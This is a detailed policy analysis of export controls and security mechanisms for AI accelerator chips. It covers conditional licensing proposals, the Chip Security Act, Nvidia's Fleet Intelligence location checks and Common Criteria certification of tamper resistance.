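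The laboratory testing may be the more useful precedent. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It picks a representative sample from each batch and confirms figures such as processing speed, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. These tests don't measure security, but an independent body that already has the samples could also check, at little extra cost, that each one attests correctly. Testing whether the safeguard resists attack takes much longer and makes sense only once per design.

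### Easier licences for safeguarded chips

Conditional export controls reward a chip designer with access to customers. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* based a 2025 proposal on a licence exception then in the rules, which let a company in most countries other than the closest American allies and the embargoed states receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence. Smugglers could exploit this exception by setting up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each.

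Burga's proposal would lower the limit to 200 chips for buyers in higher-risk countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and India. A chip model with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the limit of 1,700. To get the certificate, a designer would have to satisfy BIS on two points:

- The chip lets BIS and the exporter check regularly, for example every month, that it has not moved to a forbidden destination, or it becomes much less useful for training advanced AI if it has. A designer could offer both.
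- The mechanism resists tampering or reveals it, and defeating it takes time or money in proportion to the number of chips.

The second condition addresses the weakness of location checks discussed earlier. The checks would fail this condition if one fast private link could fool them for a whole data centre. Location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule appeared, and mechanisms that slow the chip could qualify after ten months.

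One certificate would cover every identical chip. The designer would have to prove that the chip qualifies and pay for the evaluations, because BIS lacks the staff. BIS could revoke the certificate.

The value of such a certificate depends on how many sales the designer would lose without it. Suppose a customer wants the full 1,700 chips each year for four years. Certification allows 6,000 more chips over that period than the lower limit would. At $25,000 per chip and Nvidia's 74.8 per cent margin, those chips bring in $112 million of gross profit. If the designer could have sold 90 per cent of them anyway, to other customers or under ordinary licences, the certificate is worth $11.2 million per customer.

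The table compares this with the cost of each grade of safeguard. The costs for location checks are CSIS's figures, and the rest are the assumed costs from the earlier example. The designer is assumed to pay for everything and to fit the safeguard only to the extra chips.

| Safeguard | Fixed cost over four years | Customers needed if 10% of the extra sales would be lost | Customers needed if all would be lost |
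|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | $11–51 million | 1–5 | 1 |
| Secure element and location checks | $65–105 million | 6–10 | 1 |
| Enclosure, secure element and location checks | $165–205 million | 25–31 | 2 |

A handful of customers would pay for location checks, and a few dozen would quite plausibly pay for an enclosure. During a shortage, however, the certificate may be worth nothing. If other buyers will take every chip at the same price, the designer loses no sales by ignoring the offer. The reward grows as supply catches up with demand, but foreign customers can then also start refusing safeguarded chips.

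Burga argues that the offer should be voluntary because a blanket requirement could force companies to install mechanisms that aren't ready, whereas a reward lets them choose which to develop. Burga would accept a requirement for location checks, which recent chips can already support. The offer has a precedent in a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. The large American cloud companies now advertise services that meet the standard. Strong encryption was already on the market in 2016, though, so the rule shows that companies will adopt a known technique in return for easier exports, but it is much weaker evidence that they would invent a new one.

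### The draft rule of March 2026

The Trump administration considered a condition of this sort in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported a draft that would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators, on terms that depended on the number of chips.

Relaying a Reuters report, Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* describes a draft US export rule under which even orders below 1,000 chips might have needed a licence. A seller could have avoided this only if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented buyers from linking them into a cluster. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes faster approval for orders of up to 1,000 chips, rather than an exemption.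 Buyers of larger numbers would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. Orders of 200,000 chips or more might have required security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

A ban on linking chips restricts buyers much more than a location check does. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so the ban would have made small orders unattractive to anyone secretly assembling a training cluster. It would also have hurt an honest buyer with 500 chips whose model was too large to fit on one chip.

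Commerce sent the draft to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March. An official said it "was always a draft", according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, while a former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration. The withdrawal came too early to show much about whether sellers would have accepted the condition.

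The rule that BIS did issue, in force since 19 November 2026, removed the licence exception that Burga's proposal depended on. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removed a special authorisation for data centres. One version of that authorisation required applicants to show they could verify that their chips stayed in the permitted country. Burga had called it the most concrete conditional control BIS had adopted. The practical loss was small, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing both provisions.

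The new rule requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for buyers whose parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The exclusion depends on who owns the buyer, so accepting a safeguard is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify.

The November rule makes Burga's idea more attractive in one respect, because a designer gains more from an exemption when more sales need a licence. But Burga can no longer argue that a broken safeguard would do no harm, which was one of the proposal's main reassurances. That argument relied on the proposal tightening the rules only for uncertified chips and keeping the old limit for certified ones. Restoring that limit now would loosen the rules for most of the countries on Burga's list, so a broken safeguard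 would let through chips that currently need a licence.

### When nobody can claim the loss

A liability shift would not work for smuggled accelerators as it does for counterfeit cards, because the loss could not be measured or traced. A bank that loses $400 to a counterfeit card knows the sum and can demand it from the shop's bank. People harmed by a smuggled accelerator would have no such claim, since the harm might be a better Chinese weapon or a cyberattack years later, and nobody could link it to one chip or to the operator that let the chip go.

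A contract or law could instead set a fixed payment, due when investigators find a chip somewhere it shouldn't be. The payment would have to be large, because investigators miss most such chips. Using the earlier figures of $12,500 to $25,000 profit per chip and a one-in-four chance of detection, it would have to be $50,000 to $100,000 per chip to remove the expected profit. A shell company with no assets would not pay, so the seller would need a deposit or a guarantee from somebody solvent.

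A mandate can make owners pay for the device, but the public still has to pay for someone to read the results, because no victim complains when the device stops working. A shop that installs a faulty payment terminal soon hears from its customers and its bank, whereas an operator whose chips stop sending signed replies hears from nobody unless a public agency is watching.

The people who benefit are also absent when a regulator sets a price ceiling. Germany considered what a household could gain from a smart meter when it set its first ceilings. The same method would produce a ceiling close to zero for accelerators, because a location check saves an honest cloud company almost nothing. The regulator would have to value the public's protection without a market price to guide it, while the companies that pay argue for a lower figure.

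A fee on sales gives the government a financial reason to approve exports, because it collects money from each one whether or not the export does harm. With a 25 per cent fee, refusing a licence for 100,000 chips costs the Treasury about $625 million. A lower fee for chips with a working safeguard would reward the seller for reducing the risk, but the Treasury would earn more from each unprotected chip.

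Conditional licensing relies on exporters to report their own failures. Burga's draft text obliges them to tell BIS at once if they learn that someone is defeating a certified mechanism, and BIS can then withdraw the certificate. This discourages exporters from looking for weaknesses, because they only have to report what they learn and a report could put their sales at risk. A broken location check also wouldn't cause the kind of fraud losses that would eventually alert banks to a broken payment card chip. BIS would therefore need its own testers, with a budget that doesn't depend on the exporter.

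## What US law and Nvidia's terms require, and of whom

In December 2026, Congress came close to making safeguards compulsory for exported accelerators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of that bill included the Act (The Korea Times, November 2026, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*), but the House's version lacked comparable rules on chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

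On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed to enter the final defence bill. Eastland's sources said that the Act had changed little and that the final text could appear within days. When Eastland reported this, negotiators had not released the text and neither chamber had voted on it. The Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers without endorsing it.

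Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the Act, proposed adding all of it to the House defence bill in June (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). His text is a good guide to the coming law if the later changes really were minimal, but the negotiators may have worked from the Senate's wording.

### A duty on chips

Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary adds.

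The clause attaches this duty to the chip without naming a company that must fulfil it. Congress would leave that choice to Commerce, which would have to ask the public which "categories of persons" its rule should bind. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate of the version the committee approved in March, assumes the duty would fall on exporters. That is the most likely outcome, because exporters already need licences and BIS can attach conditions to those licences.

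But an exporter may be unable to comply alone. A Taiwanese server maker that ships Nvidia accelerators to Malaysia can send inspectors, but it can't write firmware that the chips will accept. If Commerce put the duty on the server maker and favoured pings, the server maker would need Nvidia to provide the mechanism.

The June text leaves out several groups of companies and chips:

- Foundries such as TSMC have no duty to provide mechanisms unless they also design the chips.
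- Chips that nobody designed or marketed for data centres fall outside the Act, as do ordinary central processors and most network-switch chips.
- Chips inside the United States are exempt.

The second exclusion exempts makers of gaming cards, although some customers use such cards for data-centre work. The third creates a gap for smugglers, because a chip sold to an American buyer need not be enrolled in any location scheme. If the buyer secretly ships an unenrolled chip abroad, no server will check its location.

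A separate clause allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and to require the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chip, including foundries. Breaking any of these rules would violate the main US export-control statute.

### Audits, company statements and pings

Commerce could accept several kinds of mechanism and vary its requirements by region and by company. The June text lists three kinds and lets the Secretary approve any other that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

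One is a periodic audit or inventory at the user's approved site. Commerce would have to decide who carries it out, how often, and whether the owner gets advance notice.

Another is a periodic "attestation" by a company, which here means the company's own statement that it can account for all its chips. In chip security, the word refers to a statement signed by a chip. An American company or its subsidiary can use this route if it certifies that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. A foreign company that the Secretary considers reliable can also make such statements, but the text doesn't specify what control it must prove.

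The remaining listed mechanism is a ping from a "trusted landmark server" to secure software or firmware. The text doesn't specify who must trust the server or who may run it, so Nvidia could apparently run the servers that verify its own chips.

Under these options, an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could file a statement about its chips, while a local company next door without the Secretary's approval would need audits or pings for identical chips. This is partly justified, because American companies have more to lose from breaking US law and American investigators can reach them more easily. But the statement is only as reliable as the company's stock control, which could fail if the employee who counts the chips is also removing them.

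### Deadlines and reports of failure

Commerce would have to start studying mechanisms and their costs on the day the Act became law. If that day were 31 December 2026, the other deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on mechanisms and costs | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
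| First study of stronger safeguards | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Any requirement for stronger safeguards | 2 years after that study | 31 December 2030 |

Commerce could therefore have as little as 95 days to collect comments on its proposal and finish the rule. It would also have to limit the rule to techniques feasible on the day of enactment, so the first requirement could not include a technique invented in mid-2027.

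The July report must recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. The final rule binds only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations, so a cautious report would produce a weak rule. Companies that dislike the Act therefore have a strong reason to concentrate their lobbying on Commerce in the first half of 2027.

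The June 2026 text also lets Commerce decide whether failed checks must be reported. The final rule "may" require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. An earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), required licence holders to report if they obtained "credible information" of diversion or tampering.

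The newer trigger, a missing reply, is better because it requires no investigation, whereas a company can avoid obtaining credible information by not looking for it. But the improvement is lost if Commerce leaves out the reporting duty, because location checks could then run worldwide without anyone having to tell the government about chips that stopped responding.

### Stronger safeguards and kill switches

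The study due after two years would cover ways to prevent tampering. Commerce would have to examine what each method costs, how much it slows the chip, whether it introduces new vulnerabilities and how well it detects diversion. The department would repeat the study annually for three more years.

Commerce must also estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each method "at-scale". This is one of the most useful provisions in the Act, because the value of a location check depends on whether a smuggler must attack every chip separately or can fool the verifier for a whole data centre at once. A published estimate would give buyers and Congress some way to compare safeguards. But the requirement applies only to the later studies, so the first rule would take effect a year before Commerce had to produce an estimate.

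After a study, Commerce may require stronger safeguards but doesn't have to. The marked-up 2025 draft includes wording that Commerce "shall" require them if it finds them appropriate. The draft also lists two subjects for study that are not in the June text: ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The Act has thus moved closer to a pure anti-smuggling measure, although Commerce can still study any method it considers appropriate.

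The Act cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This provision doesn't forbid Commerce to seek such a mechanism under another law, and a further clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

The same list covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware, so the first rule should require no more than software or firmware. A tamper-responding enclosure could still become a requirement later, since its main purpose is not to locate the chip.

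The Secretary can also waive the requirements, but only after finding that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that existing export powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary must also give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Those conditions make a quiet waiver difficult, though a Secretary who opposed the Act could get much the same result with a weak initial report.

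### No money, certifier or test

The June text requires Commerce to "develop incentives" for industry and support research, but it appropriates no money, so Congress would have to fund both separately. The cheapest incentive is easier access to foreign customers, and Commerce must advise Congress on whether to loosen export controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each a year. That comes to $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. These employees would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not cover landmark servers, travelling inspectors or a test laboratory. The total of $2.4 million a year is slightly less than the $2.5 million a year that CSIS estimates for the smallest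 worldwide server network, excluding the cost of examining suspicious readings.

In the same document, the Congressional Budget Office found that the Act's private-sector mandate would cost less than $214 million, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as large. This doesn't show that the Act is cheap for companies, because the office counted only the duty to supply information, and only for companies that don't need a licence. It left out the cost of the mechanisms because exporters have no right to a licence, so the conditions attached to one don't legally count as a mandate. If a company spent $50 million a year on location servers to keep its licences, none of that spending would count towards the total.

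The text also does not name a certifier. The 2025 draft's stated purpose is to make Commerce "issue standards", but neither it nor the June text contains a technical standard. Phrases such as "reliable verification" and "significant confidence" are not quantified. Commerce could set an error rate, a maximum distance or a minimum cost of attack and ask an outside laboratory to test for it, or it could accept a company's description of its own system.

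The lack of detail helps because a distance limit written into law in 2026 might suit Singapore and be useless in Hanoi. But it also leaves the most technical decisions to an agency that would gain ten employees, most of whom would be busy with licences and reports.

### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia announced on 30 November that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to begin a week of congressional hearings, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

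The neocloud installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads operating data without changing any settings and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence then uses that data and communication delays to judge whether the chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

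Nvidia pays for the service, at least initially. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) described it as free when it became generally available in May, and Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), which reports the new requirement, also calls it free. The neocloud still has to install the program, keep it running and explain any gaps.

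Nvidia and its customer therefore see the data first. When BIS inspects a site, it can use the results to help show which chips are there. Neither TecnoAndroid nor TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* mentions a live feed to the agency. If chips stopped replying, BIS would apparently find out only from Nvidia or at its next inspection.

Outsiders can check part of the system. Anyone can read the open-source program to see what it collects, and an inspector can compare Nvidia's list with the serial numbers in the racks. The service that interprets the data is harder to examine, and Nvidia also controls the certificates and reference values used for attestation. TechRadar reports that Nvidia will create the post of chief compliance officer, reporting directly to Huang, and will inspect customers' sites itself. These internal controls may well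 find dishonest customers, but they are a poor safeguard if Nvidia would rather not learn how many of its past sales went to smugglers.

The operator controls the servers the program runs on, so it could replace the program with one that sends false data. Attestation makes this harder, but Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer it on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, so Nvidia has less protection against forged data from them.

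Precision is also limited, to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET as cited by Voltgrid News. A single server would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond to place a chip within that distance, so Nvidia would need servers close to its customers or several whose ranges overlap. A precision of 32 km is enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not to tell a chip's approved data centre from a smuggler's warehouse across town.

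The system's limited coverage is a bigger weakness. Its roughly 100,000 GPUs equal about 5 per cent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in the first nine months of 2024 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. The new requirement will raise that share, but it applies only to neoclouds. The Chinese universities that C4ADS found buying restricted chips were not cloud companies, and a shell company can avoid the requirement by claiming to be another kind of business.

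It would suit a case like that of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, much better. Nvidia could compare the chips it had shipped with those that had reported in, and ask about the difference after weeks rather than years. This would work only if Nvidia treated a chip that never enrols as a warning and knew who received the chip after the server maker or distributor sold it.

Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for customers that refuse. During a shortage, it could penalize them heavily by selling the next batch to someone else, but that wouldn't deter a buyer that has already obtained all the chips it wants and moved them.

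If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could accept Fleet Intelligence as ping-based verification. That would make compliance cheap for Nvidia's customers, while rival chip designers would have to build a similar service or share one. It would also make Nvidia's servers the "trusted" landmarks under US law, even if no independent body had tested them.

### The laboratory test for H200s

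One US rule, issued by BIS in January 2026, already makes testing by an independent laboratory a condition for selling H200-class chips to China.

These tests certify performance. The licence policy covers chips only up to a certain capability, so the government wants evidence that a shipment contains nothing faster. A chip with a badly protected secret key or a flaw in its firmware checks could still pass, because neither affects its speed.

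The exporter is openly sending these chips to China, so their location is also not in dispute. The chips that pose the smuggling problem, such as those licensed for Malaysia, don't go through this test. American policy provides for independent testing of a chip's speed, but has so far relied on the seller to determine whether a location check can withstand the owner's attempts to defeat it.

Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, so the laboratories currently have little to do under the rule, though the rule could still matter if sales resume. Another measure in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block Blackwell-class chips from reaching China for at least 18 months but leave the less advanced H200s under the existing policy.

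### Can it be done?

The semiconductor industry's main public objection was that tracking might not work. Representative Foster answered it with his account of Nvidia's private assurances.

The dates support him, since Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that its location software existed, three months before its trade association objected. According to Eastland, Nvidia praised its "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing.

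This does not fully settle the question in Foster's favor. The association represents many companies, and some of them may have nothing comparable to Fleet Intelligence. More importantly, a system that locates cooperative customers may fail against one who fakes the replies. Nvidia has shown that it can collect location data from a large number of chips, but to meet a strict reading of "reliable verification", someone would have to try to deceive the system and publish how much effort it took.

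Cost is a weaker objection to the first rule than to later requirements, which could include new hardware. Location software costs little compared with the chips. To address concerns about cost, the June text requires a cost analysis before each stage and calls for the first set of mechanisms to be cost-effective.

The concern about new vulnerabilities deserves more attention than the sponsors have given it. A monitoring program gives attackers more software they can exploit. Commerce's record of where advanced chips are and who uses them would also be valuable to a spy or saboteur. Huizenga told The Ripon Advance that the Act would spread "best security practices". Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs confidence that exported chips don't reach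 the Chinese military. Mast gives a reason to accept some risk, but neither statement shows that the risk is small.

The text partly addresses this concern by requiring Commerce to consult security experts on the first rule. The text also may not be read as directing Commerce to require anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. But the explicit duties to examine new vulnerabilities and prioritize confidentiality apply only to the later, stronger safeguards. Commerce could close that gap by having outsiders attack the first mechanisms before the rule takes effect.

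Many of the people who know most about feasibility have money at stake. Nvidia benefits from light rules that its software already satisfies. A company that sells location technology benefits from a law that requires others to buy it, so its claim that the technology is ready deserves as much caution as a chipmaker's claim that it isn't. Successful demonstrations by such companies are useful evidence, but they would be more convincing if someone else had chosen the attacks used to test the technology.

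### Duties, payers and checkers

In the table, "likely" marks an inference on a point that the rule or announcement does not settle. The entries for the Act are based on the June 2026 text.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a mechanism for exported chips (Act) | Commerce decides; likely the exporter, with the designer's help | Likely the same companies | BIS; no outside certifier named |
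| Audit chips on site (Act, one option) | Commerce decides | Likely the exporter or operator | BIS |
| State that all chips are present (Act, one option) | An American company or another that Commerce considers reliable | That company | Commerce judges the company's controls |
| Run pings (Act, one option) | Whoever runs the trusted server; the operator keeps the chips connected | Likely the designer or exporter | No test or tester named |
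| Report failed checks (Act, if Commerce requires it) | Companies that the final rule names | Those companies | BIS |
| Supply information for the chip record (Act, on request) | Anyone in the supply chain | The company asked | BIS |
| Study mechanisms, costs and stronger safeguards (Act) | Commerce, with other departments | Taxpayers, if Congress provides the money | Congress |
| Use Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia's terms) | Foreign neoclouds install it; Nvidia runs the service | Nvidia for the service; neoclouds for their own staff | Nvidia checks neoclouds; BIS can inspect sites; no outside checker of Nvidia named |
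| Test H200-class chips bound for China (BIS rule) | An independent laboratory in the United States | Likely the exporter | BIS, when it decides on the licence |

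## What a certificate proves and what it leaves out

Neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's terms name an outside body to certify a safeguard. If the Commerce Department appointed one, its certificate would settle only one of several questions about a chip. Take an Nvidia accelerator in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Five kinds of approval could apply to it:

| Approval | Who gives it | What it covers | What it can miss |
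|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A certification body | The design of that model, in a stated version | A fault in how the factory made this chip |
| Attestation | The chip | This chip's identity and firmware at this moment | A flaw in the approved design |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | A laboratory's competence to test such chips | A mistake in testing this model |
| Site inspection | An inspector | The factory or data centre on the day of the visit | Anything that happens after the visit |
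| Licence to sell | A government | One seller's exports to one buyer | Whether the safeguard works, unless the licence demands proof |

Several of these roles appear together on a security-chip certificate from BSI (2026), the German agency that also certifies smart meter gateways. Infineon holds the certificate, the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik tested the chip, and DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, is also named on it. None of them decides whether Infineon may export the chip.

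A chip with a certified design can still be manufactured incorrectly. Suppose the design requires a different secret key in every accelerator, but a faulty machine writes the same key into 10,000 of them. The certificate remains correct because it covers only the design, and each chip passes attestation because its signature is valid and its firmware matches. But anyone who extracts the key from one chip can impersonate all 10,000. An inspection of the factory might catch the fault. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists certified sites in the same catalogue as certified products.

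The opposite can also happen. Suppose the factory did everything right, but Nvidia's approved firmware has a bug that lets an owner alter the replies to location checks. The chip passes attestation because it runs the firmware that Nvidia approved. The attestation report is accurate, but location checks can't be trusted on any chip of that model.

### What the laboratory agrees to test

Common Criteria, the method that the EU uses for tachographs and Germany for smart meter gateways, does not produce a general verdict that a product is secure. A laboratory checks written claims about a defined product. The maker sets these out in a document called the security target, which, as the evaluation company atsec (2024) explains, contains the requirements for that one product. For an accelerator's location check, five choices would largely decide what the certificate was worth:

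- The product boundary fixes which parts the laboratory examines. It could contain only the root of trust, or also the firmware that answers pings, or the whole circuit board.
- The assumed attacker has stated skills, resources and access. A stranger who can only send network traffic is much weaker than somebody with the chip on a workbench.
- The security claims state what the product must do against that attacker, such as keep its signing key secret or refuse unsigned firmware.
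- A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements for one type of product. If Nvidia and AMD both followed the same profile, a buyer could compare their certificates.
- The assurance level sets how deeply the laboratory looks.

ISO/IEC (2022) define the usual levels, EAL1 to EAL7, as ready-made packages of checks. A higher level means closer scrutiny of a product but doesn't require it to have more functions, so a chip could hold EAL6 for protecting a key and have no location check.

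A high assurance level can also rest on assumptions that make it useless for the buyer's purpose. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an automated analysis of thousands of certification records, cites a critique of a Windows version that held EAL4 although its evaluation had assumed a well-managed group of users who meant no harm. An accelerator certificate based on the same assumption would offer no assurance against a smuggler, whatever its level. ANSSI tells buyers to read each certification report together with the threats and assumptions in the security target, and warns that certification does not guarantee a product free of exploitable flaws.

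More scrutiny seems to help a little. Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products to a US database of publicly known flaws. The number of flaws hardly varied with assurance level, but products at higher levels tended to have less severe ones (a correlation of −0.28). This is weak evidence about secure elements, though, because the analysis leaves out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to that database.

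### A worked score

A guide to the revised standard, also from ISO/IEC (2022), distinguishes specification-based evaluation, in which the laboratory runs the checks that a profile prescribes, from attack-based evaluation, in which it looks for ways to defeat the product. The attack-based approach is more relevant to the threat of an owner who wants to move chips secretly, and it requires some way to compare attacks.

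Common Criteria uses points to measure how difficult an attack is. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the tables for secure chips in its draft *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The laboratory rates the time an attack takes and the expertise, knowledge of the design, number of chips and equipment it requires. It rates each factor twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip with written instructions, and adds the two results.

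The table scores two hypothetical attacks on an accelerator. Both score zero on a further factor, which covers special test samples. ENISA wrote the scale for smartcards and similar devices, so the scores here are only illustrative.

| Factor | Attack A, finding | Attack A, repeating | Attack B, finding | Attack B, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One week to a month: 3 | One week to a month: 6 | Over a month: 5 | Under an hour: 0 |
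| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 | Experts in several fields: 7 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Bespoke: 5 | Standard: 2 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 14 | 21 | 4 |

Both attacks score 25. ENISA's bands translate the score of an attack into the kind of attacker the chip can resist:

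| Score | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

The easiest workable attack determines the chip's rating. A chip vulnerable to either attack A or attack B would count as resistant to moderate attackers but would miss the top band, which the Infineon chip on BSI's 2026 certificate reached. An attack's score can also change while the chip stays the same. If someone leaked the sensitive design documents that attack B requires, the attack's score would fall by 4 points and the chip would drop a band.

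The two attacks would differ greatly for a smuggler who needed to attack 10,000 accelerators. Attack A takes between a week and a month per chip, or roughly 190 to 830 years of laboratory time in total. Attack B takes less than an hour per chip, so 20 people could finish in about three months. The total score does not show this difference because it adds one-time effort to effort that recurs with every chip.

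A certificate for location checks would be much more useful if it gave the two subtotals separately. The Chip Security Act requires later studies that estimate the cost of defeating a safeguard "at-scale", and those estimates could reasonably start from the score for repeating an attack.

ENISA's rules do cover the extreme case, in which all chips share a master key and the attack extracts it. The laboratory may then award no points for repetition, in which case Attack A would score 11 and the chip would get no rating.

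### When the owner is the attacker

The smartcard tables assume that attackers have bought the product and can study it for as long as they like. That suits a bank card, which a thief can take home. Many security designs for data centres assume that attackers lack physical access, because the cloud company guards the building and wants to protect its customers from remote attackers and from each other. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the attestation of several leading processors, whose makers had excluded such attackers from their security claims.

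The same accelerator could therefore deserve a certificate for one purpose but not another. A bank that rents the chip from a large, reputable cloud company may reasonably accept an evaluation that excludes physical attacks, but BIS can't accept that evaluation as evidence that the cloud company itself hasn't moved the chip.

The profile would also have to specify how capable the owner is. Ansari separates attackers into commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and national governments. A shell company in Singapore might give up if defeating each chip took an expert a month. A government that wanted the chips for its military might pay for hundreds of experts, and few safeguards short of a good enclosure would probably stop it. Every location scheme now available would probably fail to meet a profile aimed at governments. A profile aimed at commercial smugglers could be useful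 soon, as long as nobody mistook it for the stronger one.

For enclosures, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) offers a closer model than the smartcard. It covers tachographs, payment terminals, smart meters and the sealed modules that hold valuable keys. Several of these devices spend years with people who might gain by opening them. The document's scoring includes the attacker's window of opportunity, which for the owner of a private data centre lasts as long as the chip.

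But other parts of the scoring would make an accelerator look more secure than it is. Under the rules for security boxes, an attack that uses up more than ten working devices earns 20 points for access in the finding phase alone. That makes sense for an outsider who has to obtain each device, but not for a cloud company with thousands of accelerators in its racks. The smartcard rules go further and treat an attack as impractical if finding it takes 2,000 samples of a chip made in the millions. An operator with 10,000 accelerators already has five times that many samples, and it could try some attacks on all of them without destroying any. A profile for accelerators should give few or no points for obtaining chips.

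The laboratory also has less time than the owner. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. Evaluators can use partial results to estimate how long a slower attack would take, but they can't estimate the difficulty of an attack nobody has thought of. The owner can wait years for a researcher to publish a new attack.

### A certified part in an uncertified machine

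Suppose a server maker retrofits accelerators with a secure element that has an excellent certificate. The element protects its key well and signs every reply to a ping. But if the owner can detach it, they could ship the accelerators to Shanghai while the element stays in Kuala Lumpur and passes every check. The certificate would still be accurate, because the laboratory examined the element and not its connection to the compute die, the silicon that does the AI work.

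ENISA's rules for security boxes sort attacks by physical scale, from the whole enclosure, to the circuit board and its connections, to the inside of a chip. A certificate for a secure element covers attacks inside the chip, but the owner in this example attacks at the level of the board and its connections.

Common Criteria has a procedure called composite evaluation for products built from several parts. It is routine for smartcards, where one company makes the chip, another writes the operating system and a third may add an application. The laboratory that tested the chip prepares a confidential report for the laboratory that tests the combination. The second laboratory checks how the added software uses the chip and whether the software's developer followed the chip maker's security instructions, but it doesn't repeat the chip's evaluation. ENISA expects these checks to take one to three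 person-months of testing.

For an accelerator, the combined evaluation would have to establish at least three things:

- Each secure element works with only one compute die.
- The element and the die can each detect an imitation of the other.
- The remote verifier learns when the connection between them breaks.

The last of these need not involve a kill switch. The accelerator could carry on computing while the element stopped vouching for it.

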